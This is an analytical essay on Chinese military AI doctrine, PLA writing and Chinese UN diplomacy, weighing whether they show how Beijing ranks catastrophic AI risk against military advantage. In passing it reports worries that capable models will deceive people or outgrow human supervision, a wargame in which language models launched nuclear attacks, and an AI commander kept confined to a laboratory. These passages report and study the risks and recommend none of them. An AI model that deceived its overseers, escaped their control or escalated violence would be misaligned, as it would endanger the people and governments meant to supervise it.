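# Chinese military AI doctrine and diplomacy as evidence of how Beijing regards catastrophic AI risk

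## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the Chinese Communist Party and have been preparing for most of a decade to build AI into weapons, sensors and command posts. Over the same period, Chinese diplomats have debated limits on such weapons in United Nations meetings. Some Western analysts treat this record as evidence of how seriously China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, whether because people lose control of an advanced system or because AI helps turn a crisis into a major or nuclear war.

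In steps, the inference goes like this:

1. PLA writers treat AI as a route to military superiority.
2. The Chinese state draws on civilian AI to get there.
3. In arms talks, Chinese diplomats keep China's options open.
4. Therefore Beijing subordinates safety to advantage.

The conclusion is about how Beijing ranks advantage against safety. There is plenty of evidence that China, like other governments, wants an advantage, but much less evidence of what any government would give up for safety, and none of the premises provides that evidence directly.

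Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), stated the conclusion outright in a Foreign Affairs article titled "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe". CNAS (2023) introduced the article with a warning that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that Beijing was "sacrificing safety in pursuit of speed and supremacy". But the two hardly draw on PLA doctrine and rest their case mostly on safety culture: public optimism about technology, weak protection for whistleblowers and a habit of hiding disasters.

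Jacob Stokes, of the same institute, laid out all three military premises for a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). The dangers he lists are what Chinese military AI might do to the United States, and inferring what Chinese leaders think about risk takes a further step. The full inference is therefore something of a composite, with premises from one set of analysts and a conclusion from another.

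Others read the evidence differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants international limits on advanced AI, collected statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and interpreted them as showing a desire to coordinate. MIRI chose the quotations to be encouraging and did not compare them with anything the PLA has built. Sheehan and Singer took a middle position in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They found growing concern about loss of control in civilian documents, but judged that China still gives development more weight than risk. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), on QOSHE, Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of PLA procurement requests found that the military is seeking an advantage over the United States through AI, but called much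 of its experimentation unsurprising.

### The vocabulary behind each premise

The PLA describes its modernization in three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking that equipment through networks, and intelligentization means working AI and other new technologies into the whole force. Stokes explains that since 2020 the official aim has been to advance all three at once. "Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for the kind of war that intelligentization prepares for, in which AI shapes sensing, command, weapons and influence operations.

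Military-civil fusion, the subject of the second premise, is the Chinese state's policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military bodies. Stokes calls its scope ambiguous in practice and describes an effort to adopt selected private advances, some of them developed with foreign research partners. The Georgetown researchers write in the essay on QOSHE that Beijing uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage technology companies to adapt their products for defence.

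The third premise needs more terms because several forums overlap. Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the definition, which matters because drones range from fully remote-controlled craft to machines that could navigate, pick a target and fire alone. Most governments say they favour human control, the requirement that people keep judgment over the use of force, but they differ on how much involvement that demands. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition because otherwise both could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

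Diplomats argue about these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the treaty's detailed work on LAWS. Governments also meet separately at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). These summits issue non-binding texts that states may endorse or decline.

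Stokes called Beijing's policy on LAWS ambiguous in early 2024, and thought it left room for China to field them if the technology matures. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how those two delegations weakened the text until it only promised to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status. China, at least nominally, took the opposing side. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, lists it among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase is broad, and Russia's objections meant that China never had to accept a binding text. Even so, China's stated position is unexpected if the third premise holds without qualification.

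### Three different worries

"Safety", in the conclusion, can refer to quite different things, and people who make the argument do not always keep them apart.

One worry is that a weapon malfunctions, as in Drexel's example of a system that mistakes a school for a bunker. The harm can be terrible, but it is usually limited, and a military has its own reasons to prevent it because commanders want weapons that work as intended. Stokes suggests that the opacity of current AI models could make PLA commanders reluctant to trust them.

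Escalation to major war is a different problem because it can happen even when every machine works as designed. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Stokes adds that if AI improves both command networks and attacks on them, leaders in a crisis may feel the familiar pressure to use their forces or lose them.

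Another fear is that developers will lose control of advanced general AI, meaning that they can no longer correct or stop a system with broad abilities. Such a system might come out of a commercial laboratory, with no army involved, and do damage through deception rather than firepower. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of the scientists MIRI quotes, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks.

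The term "loss of control" is especially easy to misread. Writers use it both for a single weapon that stops responding to commands and for general AI that people can no longer correct, so a sentence about one is easily quoted as if it were about the other. The two worries are also connected in practice. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, points out that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions while the country on the receiving end struggles to tell an accident from an order. Such a malfunction could lead to escalation, and so to catastrophe, in a way that a misdirected shell normally would not.

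Even so, a government can be careful about one of these dangers without being careful about the others. Stokes expects Chinese leaders to hesitate to use AI in strategic decisions, partly because the technology is immature and partly because they insist on tight political control, above all over nuclear weapons. The same leaders could still deploy drone swarms early. Neither choice would be strong evidence of how they would treat a company training a very capable model.

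All three premises concern military power, and they bear fairly directly on attitudes to malfunction and escalation. Applying them to general AI requires the further assumption that a government has the same appetite for risk in a data centre as in a drone programme. That may be true of China, but the premises contain no evidence for it.

### Who speaks for China

The premises and the conclusion also have different subjects. The first premise is about the PLA, the third is about diplomats, and the conclusion is about "Beijing".

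The Central Military Commission, chaired by Party general secretary Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. The military's aims for AI appear in its doctrine, orders and purchases, and in the writings of its officers and scholars. These sources vary widely in authority. Defence Minister Dong Jun called for greater dialogue as rivalry over AI and outer space grows, in a September 2026 speech to delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). The speech was addressed to foreign guests and gave no instructions to PLA units or weapons designers.

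The Foreign Ministry handles the talks abroad, where it speaks mostly about escalation and control over weapons. Its Department of Arms Control has AI as a formal portfolio, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. AsiaOne reports that Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. In September 2026 Fu Cong, the permanent representative to the United Nations in New York, asked the Security Council to treat military AI cautiously, avoid an arms race and guarantee that humans always make the final decision. The PLA's own news site, 中国军网, ran the speech in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), but as a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, and its publication there does not make it military policy. In November Fu said that AI and unmanned systems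 could help to maintain peace but could also drive escalation, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

Civilian bodies are mainly responsible for general AI. The most powerful is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI. Two organizations under it released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix to the framework puts loss of control at the top of its list of principles, and that the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is guidance, not binding regulation. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese specialists actually believe. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA),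 represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges its leaders' claim of official support to be credible, but CnAISDA's exact relationship to the state is unclear.

Under the civilian framework, humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" over AI systems. Fu Cong used almost the same words about military AI. The two texts deal with different systems and different dangers, though an analyst who searched for the phrase would find two Chinese institutions apparently in agreement.

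The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, which adds to the confusion. Matt Sheehan told the China Media Project that Party documents on AI had mostly used it to mean ideological security and political stability, and had only recently begun to use it in a sense closer to Western talk of catastrophic risk. The China Media Project is warier in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which treats the Chinese understanding of safe AI as fundamentally different from the Western one.

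A statement by one of these institutions does not settle the matter for the others, mostly because of how authority is divided among them. The Foreign Ministry cannot give orders to the Central Military Commission. The Cyberspace Administration writes rules for civilian developers and users, and it is unclear how its AI framework would apply to the PLA, if at all, because the PLA already falls outside China's general data rules. Likewise, an officer who writes that AI will decide the next war does not commit the regulators to anything.

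A diplomatic arrangement can also exist without changing what officials do in a crisis. China and the United States have a military crisis hotline, yet Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says such silences occur because no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

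Her explanation is also a reason not to dismiss the diplomats. If officials wait for a line from above, then what Fu and Shen say in public is probably an approved position. But that approval covers what China will say at the UN, and what the PLA will build is a separate decision. Xi is the obvious person to connect the two, since he leads the Party and chairs the commission, and in July 2026 he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI. Someone would still have to turn his words into rules for a particular laboratory or weapons programme.

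### Diagnostic evidence

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose someone wakes to a wet street and wonders whether it rained overnight or a cleaning truck went past. Either would have left the street wet, but only rain would have wet the roofs, so a wet roof is strong evidence that it rained.

The rival hypotheses are that China's leaders put advantage before safety, and that they take catastrophic AI risk seriously while competing as great powers do. An article by a PLA officer praising AI on the battlefield seems to fit both. A government that feared losing control of general AI would still want better weapons than its rival, and would still employ officers to think about them. The Georgetown researchers found that several of the PLA's ideas resemble major American programmes. Evidence that distinguished the hypotheses would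 have to be conduct that one kind of government would avoid. For example, a careful government would not put a weapon into service over the objections of its own testers, and a government that cared only for advantage would not accept a verifiable limit on a system that it could build and its rivals might keep.

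## What Chinese military writers expect AI to do in war

Chinese officers and military academics were writing about intelligentized warfare before the leadership adopted the term. In January 2016 Pang Hongliang wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, that an intelligentized military revolution was beginning. Their interest grew that March, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. By April the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions.

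In the mid-2010s the Pentagon was promoting its Third Offset strategy, which relied on learning systems and on teams of people and machines to preserve the US military lead. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, these ideas intensified China's own search for new directions.

### How the term entered official language

Official wording changed slowly. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida) begins with the defence white paper of May 2015, in which the Chinese government described war as moving towards informatization and told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". "Smart" weapons appeared in the white paper only in a list with long-range, precise, stealthy and unmanned ones.

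Xi Jinping raised the term's status in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress that China should speed up the development of military intelligentization. Within days, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, called it a strategic opportunity to overtake rivals.

The next white paper, in July 2019, says in its official English version that war is evolving towards informatized warfare and "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", a sentence analysts have quoted ever since. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, translates the Chinese more literally, as a more tentative claim that informatized warfare is itself evolving and that there are "indications" that intelligentized warfare is emerging. Dahm also notes that a 2002 white paper announced in similar terms that war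 was becoming informatized, and that Chinese officers then argued for years about what that meant before they had a doctrine. On that reading, the 2019 sentence mostly opened a debate.

In August 2020 the PLA's National Defense University revised its *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared it with the 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. The revision added a passage on the "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentization as a requirement. The navy chapter, for instance, calls for "intelligentized equipment", where the older one discussed only mechanized and informatized systems. But the new passage is in a section on informatized local wars and treats intelligentization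 as a set of features that such wars are acquiring. Wuthnow did not think the book fundamentally rethought Chinese strategy.

The PLA may still not have adopted "winning intelligentized wars" as its formal strategy by December 2024. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute that month, described the change from "winning informatized wars" as something the PLA might do in future.

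### How AI is supposed to win battles

The first benefit Chinese military writers expect from AI is speed. They often borrow the American "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) and identify deciding as the slow step. Dong Jianmin argued in China National Defense Daily in 2019 that battlefield information changes too fast for a human brain to absorb, so a commander who relies on his own judgment alone will decide too late. The proposed remedy is to link every sensor and weapon in networks, which shortens the delay between seeing a target and acting on it, and to use software that sorts the incoming data and recommends a response.

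Xu Chunlei and two co-authors proposed a "command brain" in PLA Daily in January 2020. They wrote that existing command systems are external tools that collect, process and pass on information for a commander. A command brain would be an extension of the commander's own mind, and the two would decide jointly. It would take over much of a military staff's work, such as drafting plans, assigning units and allocating resources. Li Minghai of the National Defense University wanted the system spread across many units so that it could reconfigure itself and keep working after a cyberattack.

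AI-enabled command remains a distant prospect. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute, reports that PLA researchers regard it as the next development after unmanned systems, but see shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people as serious obstacles. The PLA has little experience of war from which to train such a system. Better simulations could help by training officers and producing data for it.

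Swarms are the most concrete proposal. Lan Shunzheng, of the Chinese think tank Yuanwang, expects 3D printing to make small drones cheap enough to launch by the hundreds or even thousands. Some would scout, some would jam radars and others would attack. The swarm could lose some drones and still complete its mission, while the defender might spend an expensive missile on each cheap drone. Xu and his co-authors added a variant they called "dormant assault", in which autonomous weapons lie hidden near an important target until activated.

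Dahm thinks that American analysts focus too much on these attacks and too little on their purpose, which is to paralyse the enemy's information systems. In his account, the PLA would first disable the networks that connect the opposing force, by physical attack and other means. It would then use long-range precision fire against units that could no longer coordinate. An air-defence battery with all its missiles left may still be useless if it receives no radar tracks. Stokes writes that Chinese scholars call this approach "systems destruction warfare" and see it as the way to win modern war, which they describe as "systems confrontation".

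AI enters because a modern military network is too large and changes too quickly for people to map during a battle. An algorithm might find the few links whose loss would do the most damage, and direct a strike or a cyberattack at them. If that worked well enough, the PLA might not have to destroy much of the enemy force at all. The plan also rewards whoever moves first, and first strikes do come up in the Chinese articles that CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) examined. (This CNA is an American research organization, not the broadcaster.)

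The writers differ most in what they mean by the last mechanism, influence over what the enemy perceives. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, describes "cognitive confrontation" as dominating opposing commanders by making better and faster decisions, which is close to the argument about speed. Li Yi, in People's Daily, included propaganda and the shaping of public opinion. Dong went much further, imagining control of the enemy's thoughts and consciousness, and a few of the articles in CNA's sample speculate about "brain control". An article on the website of Japan's Ministry of Defense calls direct control of the enemy's will the "core operational concept" of intelligentized warfare and attributes this to "Chinese thinkers", based on a book by Pang Hongliang. More Chinese texts support Dahm's account, which centres on paralysing information systems.

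### Overtaking on the curve

All this appeals to the PLA partly because its writers believe China trails the United States in military AI. The military scholars whom Dahm read all thought it was well behind. They hope for "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车), an image from motor racing in which a driver passes a faster car by taking a bend more tightly. The bends stand for changes in technology. Liu Guozhi used the same image in 2017. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, argued that the first power to make the technological breakthrough will dictate how others have to fight.

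The hope depends on a question that Chinese writers had not resolved when Iida surveyed them. Some regard intelligentized warfare as a revolution that will make older strengths obsolete, as gunpowder did. Others regard it as the highest stage of informatized warfare. If the second group is right, the leader in networks and sensors also starts with an advantage in AI, and China has little chance to overtake it. Chai and Hsieh see a "window of opportunity" for China to close the gap, but they doubt that it can catch up in the short term, partly because of American technology controls.

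Chinese authors also justify the effort by pointing to rivals' plans. In *The Changing Security Environment*, Colonel Liu describes the American defence department's AI strategy and Russia's plan for unmanned systems to make up 30 percent of its weaponry by 2025. Such plans give PLA writers a reason to want China to move quickly, whatever their government believes about catastrophic risk.

### Where people stay in charge

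The most careful Chinese treatment of the human role in Iida's survey is a PLA Daily article from April 2019 by Yuan Yun and two co-authors, at least one of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. They divide command into three levels:

- **Tactical:** AI should have the authority to command in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where people react too slowly. Humans should keep direct command if an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.
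- **Campaign:** Commanders could hand over part of their authority to plan operations, assign tasks, choose targets and allocate resources.
- **Strategic:** Humans should decide when to start and stop fighting, and should control weapons that can cause mass casualties. AI should only assist, however good it becomes.

Most of the writers in CNA's sample also keep humans in command, but a minority do not. Li Minghai expects a stage in which people and machines divide the work, followed by "neural network decisions", in which AI makes strategic choices without any human involvement. Iida found no consensus, and took the competing terms for joint decision-making as a sign that the concept was unsettled.

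These authors' reasons are more informative than their positions. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's armoured forces academy, wants humans in the central role because machines cannot match their creativity and flexibility. That reason depends on what machines can do, so an officer who accepts it might give them more authority as they improve. Yuan and colleagues also support human control, but they would keep it for strategic decisions even if AI improves rapidly, which is closer to a principle.

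Stokes expects tight Party control to hold back automation at the top, but Nouwens points out that it could also encourage automation. If corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass people whose loyalty it doubts. Both arguments rest on a concern with obedience, and neither requires the leaders to worry about AI itself.

### Which texts carry authority

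An analyst who wants to know what the PLA has decided, as opposed to what its members are discussing, has to rank these sources. Formal strategy comes from the Central Military Commission in "military strategic guidelines", which it has not made public in recent years. Among the texts that outsiders can read, the order is roughly this:

| Kind of text | Examples | Whose view it represents | What it contributes on AI |
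| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party and state documents | Xi's 2017 report, the 2019 white paper | The leadership's | A direction, in very few words |
| Official textbooks | *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) | The PLA's senior teachers' | AI as a feature of informatized war and a goal for each service |
| PLA Daily theory columns | Xu on the command brain, Yuan on autonomy | The authors', with tacit approval to publish | Most of the mechanisms |
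| Individual articles and books | Lan on swarms, Pang's book | The authors' | Details and much of the speculation |

Wuthnow calls the textbook "doctrinal teaching materials" and says it is not doctrine as such, though its authors probably had access to the guidelines or other restricted documents. Dahm describes PLA Daily columns as "far from authoritative guidance", but their publication implies that the military establishment finds their arguments acceptable. The newspaper's contributors also disagree with one another, sometimes sharply.

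The most authoritative texts contain the least detail. The leadership has said that intelligentization matters and should go faster, but the descriptions of the command brain, the swarms and the dormant weapons come almost entirely from sources in the lower half of the table. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the PLA has not issued official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, although Chinese strategists have published thousands of commentaries and articles.

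Peyton Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) shows the result of ignoring this order. Mayer presents the 2020 textbook as a decisive turn that made intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm" of future conflict, a much stronger claim than Wuthnow found in it. Mayer also writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, "is framed as an extension of intelligentization, not as an ethical dilemma". From this Mayer concludes that Beijing could field immature AGI systems earlier than democracies would, and is more willing to test high-risk applications.

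The passive verb doesn't identify who frames AGI this way. Mayer cites one article by Guo Ya-nan, published in a Chinese journal in 2024. It is evidence that one Chinese author sees AGI this way and was able to say so in print. Attributing that view to the PLA makes it look like direct evidence of how the Chinese state regards catastrophic risk. By the same method, anyone could cite the column by Yuan and colleagues to reach the opposite conclusion, that the PLA has permanently ruled out AI control of strategic decisions. Mayer, a doctoral student, has separate grounds for thinking that the PLA faces fewer legal and ethical restraints, but cites only Guo for the claim about how AGI is understood.

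### How the main studies chose their texts

The better-known Western and Japanese studies handle this problem more carefully, though they draw on much of the same material. Elsa Kania's *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs* appeared online in the Journal of Strategic Studies in May 2021 (abstract reproduced in Erickson 2021). Kania used the widest range of sources, from Xi's speeches and white papers to textbooks, military journals and PLA Daily, and read them against academic theories of how armed forces innovate. Kania concluded that the PLA wants to overtake the US military and will probably use AI differently because its strategic culture, organization and needs are different. In the notes, Kania says that PLA authors use the term "intelligentization" inconsistently and warns that one much-discussed 2016 article on AI "changing the rules of the game" was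 not an official view.

CNA's approach was narrower and more transparent. Its researchers analysed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. They found an ongoing debate over how AI and autonomy would affect war, but expected the PLA to adopt both while it worked out how to use them. They advised the US military to start preparing.

A paper by Iida, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), also relied mostly on PLA Daily and similar outlets. It was published in Japanese in 2020 and in an updated English version in January 2022. Iida found nobody who argued that AI would have only a minor effect, and saw a common view beginning to form. But there was no sign at the time that the PLA was creating units or deploying weapons specifically for intelligentized warfare.

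Nouwens concludes in a study for NBR that outsiders cannot accurately measure how much AI the PLA has integrated, because they lack systematic and reliable information. In a newer open-source analysis of PLA publications and statements up to about mid-2025, RAND (2026) still describes AI integration as central to intelligentization, and intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities.

These studies agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because CNA and Iida relied largely on PLA Daily from the same years. If the newspaper gives a skewed picture of military opinion, so do both studies. There is probably a selection effect too, since officers who think AI is overrated have less reason to write about intelligentized warfare. That may partly explain why Iida found no one arguing that AI is overrated. Kania did note that some Chinese military writing was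 more sceptical. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, was blunter about the early literature. Shephard Media's *Insight* quotes him describing Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution as "largely abstract and speculative".

Most of the texts behind the Kania, CNA and NIDS studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Chinese writers generally had in mind target recognition, game-playing programs and drones when they discussed AI, and had little reason to consider a general-purpose model that its developers might fail to control.

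### What the writing reveals about risk

The articles contain some evidence of how Chinese military writers view the danger of malfunction. Yuan and colleagues are among the more cautious writers, but in missile defence they worry that humans will react too slowly, so they want to give the machine authority to fire. PLA Daily printed this, so handing tactical decisions to AI is at least a respectable position within the PLA. But the position is not unusual among modern militaries, because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond.

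The evidence on escalation is less direct. A plan to paralyse an opponent's command networks early in a war could frighten that opponent into acting first. If an author recommends such a plan without discussing this risk, the omission shows little about whether the author, let alone the Central Military Commission, has considered it. These articles are mostly about how to win, and an officer who wants superiors to fund a new capability will dwell on its benefits.

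These writings contain almost nothing about losing control of general AI. The closest is Li Minghai's forecast that advances in neural networks could give AI deeper self-awareness and the ability to make strategic decisions by itself. Iida reports it as part of Li's case for the advantages of intelligentized command and mentions no alarm. This is one man's prediction from January 2019 about a technology that did not exist, though a reader could reasonably find it worrying from an instructor at the PLA's top university.

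None of these writers had to choose between faster decisions and reliable human command. They could promise both, but a commander with a late and poorly tested system has to give up some of one to get the other. If the Central Military Commission has made that choice, it is more likely to have recorded it in unpublished guidelines and regulations than in PLA Daily.

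## What Chinese military writers say about the dangers of AI

PLA Daily prints warnings about military AI in the same theory pages as its articles on swarms and command brains. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined whether the PLA overlooks the technology's weaknesses or knows about them and is betting on AI anyway. The study appeared in Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal.

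### A year of theory articles

Takagi read every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all, and found that 132 discussed the military use of AI. Reading every article avoided selecting only the most alarming ones, though the sample still covers only one newspaper in one year. Takagi chose 2023 because Xi had stressed intelligentization at the Party Congress in October 2022. Takagi wrongly says that the 2017 Congress did not mention intelligentization, but this error doesn't affect the counts.

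The writers foresee four main uses for AI. Military decision-making came up most often, in 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons in 27. Another 14 dealt with "cognitive domain operations", meaning efforts to shape what people believe and feel, and 10 with tracking events on the battlefield. Some writers expect AI's role in decisions to grow in phases. At first a commander would ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about similar wars in history. Later the model would draft whole operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. The evidence given for that last phase includes exam results, such as a score above 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, which is a very different task from commanding a division.

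Takagi doesn't say how many articles raise each danger, only that "many" or "some" do, so the study doesn't show even roughly how many authors worried about losing control of a weapon. But the articles raise a wide range of worries.

Several Chinese military writers start with problems with data. Reconnaissance produces masses of unlabelled material, the enemy uses decoys and camouflage, and a model trained on the resulting data may learn the wrong things. Bias in the training data, whether accidental or planted, could make a weapon malfunction. Language models can give only random answers on military subjects that their training data did not cover.

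Other articles are about weapons already in use. They warn that an unmanned weapon might act against its operator's intentions or strike first when nobody meant to start a war, and that the fighting might move too fast for political leaders to follow. Some authors also point out that AI does not understand the laws of war and has no empathy. They fear that a system could get out of control in a confusing battle and kill civilians indiscriminately, so they want a human "in the loop", meaning a person who has to approve what the system does.

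Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of these dangers and that its list of them resembles the list in American articles. That seems true of the writers and the editors who published them. The writers still want to develop military AI because they expect it to create new forms of war, and they repeat a saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them.

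### The obstacles in defence journals

Sam Bresnick's CSET study of China's military AI roadblocks used journals with a more specialized readership. Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for papers from 2020 to 2022, read 130 on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. PLA officers and academics wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers and engineers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation.

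The obstacles fall into seven areas: trustworthy AI, data, network and cyber security, sensors, communications, standards, and testing. Bresnick does not count how many concern safety and how many capability. Roughly, only trustworthy AI is mainly about safety, cyber security and testing are about both, and the other four are mostly about getting the technology to work.

Those four describe fairly mundane problems in the PLA. Combat data is scarce, and authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some of the military's other data is still on paper. Domestic sensors lag behind the best foreign ones. Drones lose contact when an enemy jams their data links, and unmanned vessels lack robust common standards. Any of these problems could cause an accident. For example, a weapon trained only on data from exercises may behave differently in combat. But the authors mostly raise them as reasons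 why the PLA might fight badly.

The writers fear that a hacker could tamper with an algorithm or take over a system, and some worry about attacks on nuclear command networks. They note that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that the tests themselves can be dangerous. They also want more testing because soldiers are less likely to use a machine they don't trust, a concern as much about effectiveness as about safety.

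The discussion of trustworthy AI comes closest to the Western literature on AI safety. Bresnick's summary lists 20 examples of concerns. Eight are about explainability, or whether people can understand why a system produced its answer, and only two are about whether people can control it. One author doubts that humans can fully control AI systems and thinks this lack of control could endanger society. Another wants restrictions on deploying military AI for a similar reason. The proportions are only suggestive because the summary gives examples rather than a count of papers.

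CSET also reports that most of the writers it cited thought the new technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. This finding should carry less weight because Bresnick's search paired "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" and "weapon". People who write papers about AI and strategic stability are likely to be worried about stability, so the search was bound to find many who were.

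There is also a bias in the other direction, because authors risk their careers if they openly criticize the PLA and may have toned down their doubts or left them out. Bresnick does not claim that any of them influence the PLA's decisions.

### The PLA Daily article on general AI

In 2023 some of the writers in Takagi's sample argued that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a technological "singularity", and that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng were much less sure in "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", which PLA Daily gave a full page on 21 January 2025. The article is a signed theory column, which is well short of policy, but its authors are not marginal figures. Both work at the College of Joint Operations of the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the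 chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and foreign analysts have sometimes read it as AGI when the writer meant general-purpose AI. There is little doubt that Rong and Hu mean AGI, because they give the Chinese term once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defines as human-level intelligence.

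Rong and Hu think AGI would improve existing weapons, but that its most disruptive effect would be to speed up science and technology in general. They also consider the argument that AGI would make wars rarer, because wars start from miscalculation and better intelligence would prevent it. They agree that AGI would prevent many mistakes, but because it is opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war, they also expect a thicker "artificial intelligence fog". They add that accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident, and that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which leaves both sides less safe.

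They add that AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Because some countries are technologically behind others, they think it very likely that someone will put immature AGI weapons on the battlefield. They do not say who, but PLA writers generally place China behind the United States, so the warning could apply to China itself.

Their discussion of deterrence contains a real dilemma. If a country refuses to let AGI fire its weapons, they argue, AGI will deter much less. If it agrees, it has put human lives in the hands of a machine with no stake in them. They mention a wargame experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. (They credit it to Cornell University, though the researchers came from Stanford and other American institutions.)

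Then they ask whether people could supervise an AGI that had surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They also mention research teams who believe humans may not be able to supervise superintelligent AI. Later they borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that a computer doesn't need killer robots if it can persuade people to pull the trigger.

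These concerns go well beyond the reliability of weapons. Even if every missile worked perfectly, the pressure to strike first would remain, and so would the question of who controls a system cleverer than its operators. Rong and Hu also treat AGI as an ethical dilemma, which contradicts Peyton Mayer's generalization about Chinese thinking, though neither they nor Mayer's single source can be taken to speak for the PLA.

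Rong and Hu's recommendations are much less developed than their warnings. They want AI to stay under human control and to be "aligned" with human values. They advise readers to "boldly embrace it and maintain caution", to study AGI deeply so as not to fall behind, and to strengthen oversight. Their first priorities for the coming period are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it. They propose no tests that a system must pass before deployment and no limit on what anyone may build. They raise the question of firing authority but do not answer it. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang writes that nobody can stop technological development and that those who see its direction will be better placed to win.

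Every authority Rong and Hu name on the control problem is Western, and they describe no Chinese experiment or accident. They have evidently followed the international debate and found it serious enough for a military audience, but this doesn't show whether anyone in the PLA has acted on it. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes one project at Rong and Hu's college, where scientists built a virtual commander for war simulations and strictly confined it to a laboratory. According to Chen, China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

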